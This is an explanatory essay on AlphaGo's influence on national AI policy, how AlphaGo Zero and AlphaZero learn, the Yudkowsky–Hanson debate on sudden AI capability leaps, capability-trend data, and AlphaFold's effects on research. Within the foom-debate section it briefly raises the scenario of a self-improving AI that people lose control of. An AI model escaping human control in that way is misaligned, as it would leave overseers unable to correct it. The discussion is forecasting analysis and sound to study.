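Lee Sedol's defeat was a national event in South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline about AI's "horrifying evolution" and a newspaper Go correspondent's report that many people had spent the evening drinking. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI by 2020. According to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, the plan included a research centre to which six companies, including Samsung, LG and Hyundai, would each contribute about 3 billion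 won. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes President Park Geun-hye as saying that Korea was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

Officials had started work on the five-year programme before the match. In August 2015, five months before DeepMind announced the match, researchers at a government institute began studying how to make Korea more competitive in AI. *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (Oh Jin-tae, 오진태, 2015) presented the results to the national science advisory council that December. *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, an ETNews article from the week of the announcement, already mentions the planned research centre and adds that the science ministry had decided to speed up its work. On 14 March, *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* (China News Service, 中国新闻网,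 2016) reported that the government would publish a large AI plan the following month. The plan came out on 17 March, so the match appears to have brought the announcement forward by at least two weeks.

It is less clear how much money the match added. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on AI funding priorities from a government research-planning institute, Lee Dong-wook (이동욱) adds up what the state would have spent on AI anyway. Existing programmes were worth 135 billion won in 2016 and were on course to total about 744 billion won by 2020, so only about 260 billion of the trillion won was new. Brain science received 35% of the 2016 money, while machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, received about 2%. Lee also describes fierce competition for the new grants, with some applicants presenting old projects as AI.

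So the match probably enlarged and hastened a policy that already existed. It added at most 260 billion won to the spending in this announcement, since the government might have raised spending anyway. The match may also have influenced later decisions. In August 2016 the government made AI one of its national strategic projects and planned to spend 768 billion won on it, though Lee Dong-wook does not say how much of this overlapped with the original trillion. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the match with making AI a familiar term among ordinary Koreans, which would have made such spending easier to defend.

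In China the influential defeat came later, in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. On 20 July China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The most direct evidence of a connection comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, they told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats had played a role in the government's ambitions. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) compares the defeats to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. But Beijing had blocked live coverage of Ke's match, so if the match influenced the plan, it probably did so through officials and their advisers more than through public pressure.

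Ke's defeat probably didn't prompt the plan. The document covers almost every field, from voice recognition and court records to Arctic robots and military security, and the government had less than two months after the match to write it. China had already adopted a three-year AI plan in May 2016, a year before Ke played, according to a list compiled by SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute. That plan came two months after Lee Sedol's defeat in Seoul, so his match may have had some influence on both Chinese plans. The same list includes an AI strategy council that Japan set up in April 2016 and a national research plan that the United States published that October. No American Go champion had been beaten, which suggests that governments had other reasons to act. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes the later Chinese plan as part of a worldwide enthusiasm for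 AI.

China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). In *China*, an extract from his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee presents the venture capital of 2017 as a response to the government's plan. Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI that year, overtaking the United States for the first time. But the plan appeared more than halfway through the year, so it can explain only part of that money. Lee also describes founders rushing to rebrand their companies as AI businesses, much as Korean applicants had rebranded their old research projects.

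## AlphaGo Zero and the dispute over sudden leaps

In October 2017, nineteen months after the match in Seoul, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned without studying human games and was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. The announcement revived an argument among AI forecasters about whether a leap in a problem-specific system suggests that general-purpose systems could improve just as suddenly. This matters because firms and workers have years to adapt to gradual gains but might have only months to adapt to a leap.

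### How AlphaGo Zero learned to play

AlphaGo Zero had one neural network, which took a board position and produced two outputs. The first, p, was a list of probabilities for each possible move (the 361 points of the board, plus passing). The second, v, was a number estimating the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The original AlphaGo used a separate network for each output. It also began by learning from thousands of human games, and its inputs included features that engineers had designed by hand (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaGo Zero's only input was the stones on the board, and its weights started at random, so both outputs were useless at first.

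A tree search turns these outputs into a better choice of move. Before each move, the program runs hundreds of simulations, each following one possible line of play from the current position. At every step, a simulation favours moves that the network gives a high probability, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that the program has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program includes that estimate in a running average for each move along the way. After the last simulation, the program counts how often it tried each move available from the current position and converts these counts into a second list of probabilities, π.

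This second list is usually better than the first because it is based on simulations of later moves. Suppose the network gives a tempting capture 40% and a quiet defensive move 10%. If the simulations show that the capture loses a large group of stones five moves later, the program tries it less and less, and the final counts might be 5% for the capture and 70% for the defence.

The program then plays whole games against itself, using π to choose the moves for both sides. When a game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the result z is 1 or −1. Every position in the game now has two training targets, the search probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible. The notation is that of Silver and colleagues, who used the same loss for AlphaZero:

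loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. For a position that led to a win, an estimate of 0.2 makes this term 0.64, and an estimate of 0.9 makes it 0.01. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If the search put all its probability on one move, this term is 2.3 when the network gave that move 10%, and 0.5 when the network gave it 60%. The last term discourages very large weights, which helps to stop the network from memorising its training games.

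The improved network makes the next round of searches better, those searches produce better training targets, and the cycle repeats. Errors in the network's estimates don't simply compound, because the rules of Go determine who won each game.

After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Silver and Hassabis compare the programs by Elo rating, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. They rate the version that beat Lee at about 3,700, Master at about 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000. To play, AlphaGo Zero needed only 4 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee.

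### One method, three networks

Two months later, DeepMind applied the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. It had to make some changes because AlphaGo Zero had exploited peculiarities of Go. For example, rotating the board makes no difference in Go, so DeepMind had made eight training examples from each position. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. The AlphaZero team dropped this trick and allowed for draws.

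| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training. That figure is a little misleading because 5,000 TPU chips were generating its practice games, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

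*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be "general *and* strong". The method is general, but each trained network still plays only one game. The Go network has 362 outputs, one for each possible Go move, and none of them can represent a chess move. The chess network has 4,672 outputs and the shogi network 11,259. Their inputs also differ. For example, the chess network's input includes whether each side may still castle.

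The method also works only on problems with exact rules, because the search must compute which position follows each move and when the game is over. Each simulation must take little compute, because training requires so many of them. If a chess game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, AlphaZero's 44 million practice games at 800 simulations a move add up to about 3.5 trillion simulations. The method also needs a clear score, because without a definite result it would have nothing to train on. Hassabis adds that AlphaZero could master only two-player games of perfect information, in which both players can see everything.

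Few jobs meet these conditions. A landlord negotiating a lease has no rulebook that lists the tenant's possible replies, each attempt takes weeks, and people may disagree about who got the better deal. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind later used AlphaZero's method in a mathematics system called AlphaProof. Silver and Hassabis hoped similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials.

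### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been debating the speed of AI progress since 2008. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that an AI able to improve itself could become vastly more intelligent than people within a few hours to a few years. The two called this scenario "foom". Hanson, an economist, agreed that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but expected the growth to be spread across the world. He thought many firms would make improvements and learn from one another, so no single project would get far ahead.

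They disagreed partly about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. If AI progress is very lumpy, a single discovery could put one team far ahead of everyone else.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the new program counted against Hanson's view in several ways. Hanson had doubted that a system's basic design, or architecture, would matter much compared with accumulated knowledge about each field. But DeepMind got a better player by discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go and simplifying the design. Hanson had also expected AI developers to depend on specialised components from many other firms, which would keep any one developer from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero needed few such components, and nobody else could match it at the time. Finally, Go programs had gone from never coming close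 to beating a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any self-improving AI. Yudkowsky admitted that this was faster than he would have predicted.

The computer scientist Satinder Singh drew a similar lesson. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes his conclusion that AIs based on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

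Hanson replied that a Go program has the scope of a single product. Individual products often improve in large jumps, because one clever idea can transform a washing machine or a piece of software. Nations grow much more steadily, because their output combines the work of many firms and any one innovation makes little difference to the total. A human-level AI would have to be competent at nearly all the mental work in an economy, so its scope would be closer to a nation's than to a product's. Hanson therefore expected it to come from many small innovations by many teams, as most broad software does.

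He also thought AlphaGo Zero's success was less unusual than it appeared. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. To solve most practical problems, programmers have to combine many of these tools in complicated ways, and the details of the combination matter more than any one tool.

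Hanson also argued that one large advance is weak evidence about the usual size of advances, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi came from the same method as the first advance, so they hardly count as separate discoveries.

Yudkowsky's most serious objection was that Hanson's view might be refuted only when it was too late. If every leap in a narrow system is consistent with gradual progress in general ones, the first clear counterexample would be a leap in a general system, and by then people might already have lost control of it. He accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise endlessly, and that Hanson could argue the real world takes much longer to learn about. But he called that claim about the real world a "world-wrecking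 assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and wanted people to look for evidence against it in advance.

This is a good reason to take the possibility of a leap seriously, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Hanson also proposed a test that could be run immediately. After adjusting for each field's average, the distribution of citations among papers is nearly the same in most research fields. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. Hanson acknowledged that the test has a weakness, because citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field, which would make every field look equally lumpy.

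Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly wrong about how broad systems would arise. Hanson estimated in 2017 that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress, which now looks far too slow. As Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, large language models got most of their breadth from one fairly simple design rather than from thousands of specialised components. But they absorbed an enormous amount of accumulated human knowledge from text, whereas AlphaGo Zero had succeeded without any.

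### When many skills improve together

Yudkowsky and Hanson could agree that AI sometimes improves suddenly at a single skill. It is harder to say whether its average performance across many skills can improve suddenly too. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows what this depends on.

Imagine that an economy needs 100 equally important skills. Each year AI improves at all of them by varying amounts, and the amount varies equally for every skill. Let r be the correlation between the improvements in any two skills, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always rise together. The variation in the average, measured by its standard deviation and expressed as a fraction of the variation in one skill, is:

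√((1 + 99r) / 100)

If the skills improve independently, r is 0 and the average varies only one-tenth as much as a single skill. A leap in one skill barely shows up, because the other 99 are unlikely to leap in the same year. But if r is 0.5, the average varies about 0.71 times as much as a single skill, so most of the lumpiness survives. Averaging over more skills hardly helps:

| Correlation between skills | Variation in the average of 100 skills | Variation in the average of 10,000 skills |
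|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Hanson's comparison with a nation therefore works only if different skills improve almost independently. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the average of 100 skills more than three times as variable as it would be with no correlation. Independence is a reasonable assumption for separate problem-specific systems, since a better Go program does not improve a bank's loan model. It is much less reasonable for the skills of one large language model, which share the same weights and training and all change at once when the developer releases a new version.

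However, a shared source doesn't guarantee leaps, because a model's skills can rise together in small steps if each new model is only slightly better than the last. A leap in ability also doesn't have to cause a leap in the economy, since firms adopt new models at different times and some never do. Problem-specific systems can share a source too if developers build them with the same general method, as with AlphaZero's three games.

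### Chess, Go and older technologies

Past technologies give some idea of how common leaps are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a leap by how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. In its example, a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

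AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied this method to 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 12 had one of more than a century that was clearly outside the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for instance, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. But the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so these proportions are closer to an upper limit than to a normal rate.

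Computer chess was one of the smooth trends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. It used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The largest discontinuity was four years, in 2008. It was partly an artefact, because the association moved some programs to much faster computers around the time a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

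These ratings leave out Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, but they may help explain why its victory seemed so sudden. Even if programs improve steadily, the first win against the world champion has to happen on a particular day. The public saw the winner change suddenly, although chess software was improving at much the same rate before and after. Deep Blue's victory may therefore not have been a leap by the report's definition.

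Progress in Go looks less smooth, but *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), written just before the Seoul match, argued that AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui was less surprising than it seemed. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more computing power than any earlier Go program. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. The smallest version that DeepMind tested was only slightly better than the best existing programs. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program.

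Rival programs were already improving quickly by adding neural networks. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, only about a year too early. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't obvious whether it was ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

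AlphaGo Zero weakens part of this explanation. It used no human data and played with a twelfth as many chips as the version it beat 100–0. Brundage had written beforehand that learning entirely from self-play would be more impressive. Still, the project depended on a large, expert team and a great deal of computing power for training, and earlier Go programmers had neither. So the improvement in computer Go was probably a real leap, but it owed a lot to a sudden increase in effort.

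That also roughly fits the view of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took up Hanson's side of the argument. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thinks progress is usually smooth on whatever people are trying hard to improve, because they will already have made any easy improvements. Many people had worked on chess programs for decades. Go had attracted much less effort until DeepMind took it on, so there was more room for a jump. By this reasoning, valuable general-purpose models should improve fairly smoothly, since several rich companies are competing to improve them. Christiano isn't certain, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

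Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth in hindsight on a carefully chosen measure without having looked smooth to anyone at the time. This is a fair criticism of trend-based forecasts, because people want to know when AI will be able to do a particular job, and they can't necessarily learn that from a smooth curve.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the main arguments for expecting a leap near human-level AI and finds none of them convincing, though it considers the question open. It discusses the suggestion that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in one system's ability to play several games, but doesn't verify this, and doubts that anyone had tried hard to improve that ability before. It adds that a single leap would be little evidence of where to expect others.

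### Smooth averages and abrupt skills in language models

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar contrast in language models. As developers used more data and computing power, the models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly, but some skills appeared abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time, whereas the version with 175 billion parameters was right about 80% of the time.

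The way people score a skill can exaggerate such jumps. Suppose an answer has three digits and counts as correct only if all three are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 12.5% to about 86%. Accuracy per digit has less than doubled, but the score is almost seven times as high. Yet an accountant has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters commercially. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point about smooth curves.

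The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available record of progress in general-purpose models as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy to be useful. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is an S-shaped function of α(C − D). If α is 0.2, for example, a rise of 14 points in capability can take a score from 20% to 80%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

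The best score rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until late 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first record-setting reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 4 points above the earlier trend, or roughly eight months of progress at the earlier rate. The faster pace mattered more than this initial jump, because in the following year the leading models made gains that would have taken more than two years at the old rate.

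Progress then became steady. Thirteen models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and each scored within about 2 points (two months of progress) of a straight line. Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, so some of the agreement is automatic, but a large leap would still have been obvious.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the last of these records, 162, in June 2026, and no model released by mid-August beat it. If the trend continues, Epoch AI's line will reach about 168 on 12 November 2026, and a record set then would have a 90% chance of being between 164 and 174. A new model would have to be more than five months ahead of the trend to score above that range.

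AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is of little use here. The index rose by about 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which is six years of progress at the rate before reasoning models. Even if one company had made that entire gain overnight, the jump would have fallen short of the threshold.

Rivals have also caught up quickly. Epoch AI found, in data up to mid-2026, that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that no model since had led for a third as long. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157, a level the leading American models had passed only four months earlier. In the same month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 2 points of Claude Fable 5, which was then a month old. This fits Hanson's expectation that no team would get very far ahead, but it doesn't support his expectation of slow progress.

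### Do the skills of one model leap together?

Different benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks quite well. The main pattern left over is "Claudiness", a profile of strengths and weaknesses typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

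The formula for the 100 skills needs the correlation between improvements, but Epoch AI's figure of 0.68 is the correlation between levels, so it doesn't show that leaps in general-purpose AI would hardly average out. A model from 2026 is better than one from 2023 at almost everything, so scores on different tests would be correlated even if each skill had improved in different months and for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations for this reason. A better test would compare how much each skill improved from one model to the next, after removing the general trend.

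The index can't settle the matter either, because it assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, gives simplicity as the main reason for this choice.

The arrival of reasoning models offers more direct evidence about improvements. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. The first three jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as before. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but there was little earlier data for comparison.

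So a single change in training improved several skills at once, as one would expect if they share a source. But the measures that accelerated are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Improvements within this group of skills are probably substantially correlated with one another, and less correlated with improvements in skills such as negotiating or managing people. If so, general-purpose AI could improve abruptly in a few large occupations while its average effect on the economy rose more smoothly.

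None of this directly tests Yudkowsky's original concern, which was about AI that improves itself. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it. Progress should then speed up over several generations of models, and forecasters would see the index rise more steeply before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky thinks there may be no such warning. He compares the decisive advance to the first nuclear bomb, which had no slightly weaker predecessor.

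## AlphaFold: a specialised system with wide scientific use

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in 2017, Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments. AlphaFold 2 is problem-specific because it does one task, but scientists use its output in many kinds of research. This wide use makes it harder to reconcile with the economic claim than any Go program.

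### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). In five decades, laboratories had published about 130,000 different structures, which covered less than 0.1% of known proteins.

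AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the program first searches databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too.

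A neural network then works on two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates both tables 48 times, using each to correct the other. The second table has to describe a shape that can exist in space. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network adjusts the entry for each pair using the other two pairs in each such group of three. Another part of the network turns the tables into a position and an orientation for each amino acid. The program feeds the result back through the network a few times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

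DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The training penalty increased with the distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions, up to a cap, with both positions taken relative to each amino acid in turn. DeepMind then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

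The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests structure-prediction programs every two years on proteins whose structures have not yet been made public, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8. The review article *Protein Structure Prediction* compares methods by TM-score, a measure of overall similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. It puts AlphaFold 2 at 0.91 and the closest rival in its comparison, the biochemist David Baker's group, at 0.74.

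AlphaFold2 was a large improvement even on DeepMind's own earlier work. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, give the best median scores on the hardest targets, those with no similar known structure. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best median score was about 40 in 2016, 59 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold competed, and 87 in 2020, when AlphaFold2 did.

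### What AlphaFold took from AlphaGo

Hassabis presents AlphaFold as a consequence of AlphaGo's victory. In his account, AlphaGo's ability to navigate the enormous number of possible Go positions showed that AI might cope with the complexity of the physical world. However, DeepMind did not reuse AlphaGo's method for AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 does not play against itself, search a tree of moves or learn from wins and losses, and Bouatta and colleagues noted in 2021 that no version of AlphaFold disclosed by then used reinforcement learning.

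They think the two problems themselves have more in common. Both have a vast number of possible answers and a clear measure of success, and DeepMind had enough data to train on for both. But AlphaGo Zero could make its own data, whereas no rule like Go's scoring can be used to check whether a predicted protein shape is right. AlphaFold 2 did train on its own predictions, which looks a little like self-play, but DeepMind used only the network's own confidence to choose which predictions to keep. DeepMind depended on other people's experiments for direct evidence about shapes.

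AlphaFold 2 resembles a chatbot in some of its techniques. Fortune (2025) describes it as a Transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, trained on protein data instead of text. Jumper and colleagues also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the aligned sequences, much as Google had trained its language model BERT.

DeepMind seems to have carried over people, confidence and a taste for problems with clear scores from its work on Go. Hassabis and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, both co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, recalls in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* that DeepMind chose protein folding because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have taken AlphaGo as evidence that DeepMind would solve other problems of this kind,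 but it was much weaker evidence about how widely self-play would work.

### How one prediction feeds other work

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and a database of 365,000 predicted protein structures for free. A year later the database held over 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein except those of viruses, which DeepMind left out for safety reasons. Hassabis said in March 2026 that more than 3 million researchers use it. He and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

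A protein's structure is a starting point for other work, unlike a good move in Go, which is useful only in that game. Hill and Stein give an example from the biologist Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which had found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and attach to Bouncer, and their experiments confirmed it. Other scientists use predicted structures to look for drugs, design vaccines or modify enzymes that break down waste. Each prediction has to be made only once, and any number of people can then use it.

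Spending on the original task is therefore a poor guide to AlphaFold's value. Hill and Stein's data contain about 8,500 new experimental structures a year, excluding near-duplicates. If each costs between $100,000 and $300,000, laboratories spend roughly $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion a year on them, in a world economy of over $100 trillion. Even if a system made all this work free, the savings would be tiny relative to the world economy, but this calculation leaves out the gains from faster research.

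Few other narrow tasks are likely to have both as many later uses and as good training data as protein structure prediction. Laboratories had already published 130,000 structures, which DeepMind could download for free. At $100,000 each, the experiments behind them would have cost about $13 billion.

### Measured effects on research

AlphaFold has not reduced laboratory work on protein structures. Hill and Stein found that scientists deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after July 2021 as before. One reason is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know its shape when a particular drug is attached. Predictions can also be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. They add that experts may prefer to keep doing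 what they trained to do.

The experiments did become easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, scientists can save a lot of work by fitting their data to a similar structure they already have. Before AlphaFold, they did this for just under half of the proteins with no known relative. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points because they could use a prediction as the similar structure.

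Hill and Stein measured the effect on other biology by comparing proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that didn't. Their sample was 546,646 proteins from a database whose curators select for biological importance. AlphaFold added little to what scientists knew about the 8% or so that already had a structure, but it gave the rest their first one. After the release, papers about proteins without an earlier structure increased by 16–25% relative to papers about those with one, and by 35–40% by 2024. These counts exclude papers that only report structures.

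The increase is measured relative to the growth in papers on already solved proteins. For example, if papers on those proteins rise from 100 to 110 a year and papers on newly predicted ones rise from 10 to 13.4, the first group grows by 10% and the second by 34%. Dividing 1.34 by 1.10 gives 1.22, a relative increase of 22%. Total research grows by much less than 22% in this example, and in practice some of the extra attention may have been diverted from familiar proteins. Still, AlphaFold probably caused much of the shift, because the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021 and papers about the newly predicted proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold.

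*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared scientists and papers instead of proteins. Its baseline was ordinary structural biology, and it also looked at work that built on other leading methods of the period. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods and the report.

| Outcome | Work building on AlphaFold 2, compared with the baseline | Compared with other leading methods |
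|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more | Larger increase |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more | Similar |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23–34% higher | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | About twice as high | Larger increase |

The clinical result holds for individual papers but not for researchers, who were no more likely than the baseline group to have clinical articles cite their work. The patent result is weak evidence about AlphaFold in particular, since other new methods did about as well. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that they cannot establish cause and effect, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. This could explain why they found a large increase in experimental structures among AlphaFold's users even though the worldwide total hardly changed.

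Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, deal with part of this problem by following the same proteins over time. They compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently with proteins that it does not. For a protein predicted confidently from end to end, the rate of new experimental structures rose by 41%, and the rate of follow-up structures for proteins that already had one rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. These increases and the flat worldwide total could both be right if laboratories moved effort from poorly predicted proteins to well predicted ones.

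The studies disagree about whether AlphaFold leads scientists to study less familiar proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson associate it with more unusual structures, and Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also argue, in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, that it can widen research. Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures from new protein families, and worry that future AI systems will have less varied data to learn from. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Biologists can write more papers about little-known proteins, as Hill and Stein found, while laboratories do their expensive experiments on more familiar ones.

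### From faster research to approved medicines

To develop a typical drug, researchers first have to show that a protein plays a part in a disease. They then look for a molecule that binds to the protein, test it in animals and finally test it in people. A predicted structure helps mainly with the first two steps.

By 2024, papers linking proteins to disease had risen sharply for proteins with newly predicted structures, relative to other proteins. But Hill and Stein found no significant increase in published tests of whether potential drugs bind to these proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of their work secret. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure isn't enough to justify a search for drugs when biologists still know little about what the protein does. A shortage of possible targets is a less likely reason, because approved drugs act on only about 15% of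 the roughly 4,500 human proteins that drugs might affect.

It is also too early to expect medicines. Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began with a structure released in 2021 would normally finish between 2031 and 2036. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which Hassabis founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI, raised $5 billion in November 2026 and reported good results from preclinical research, but had not yet started a clinical trial. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) reports that the company originally hoped to start one by the end of 2025 and now aims for the end of 2026.

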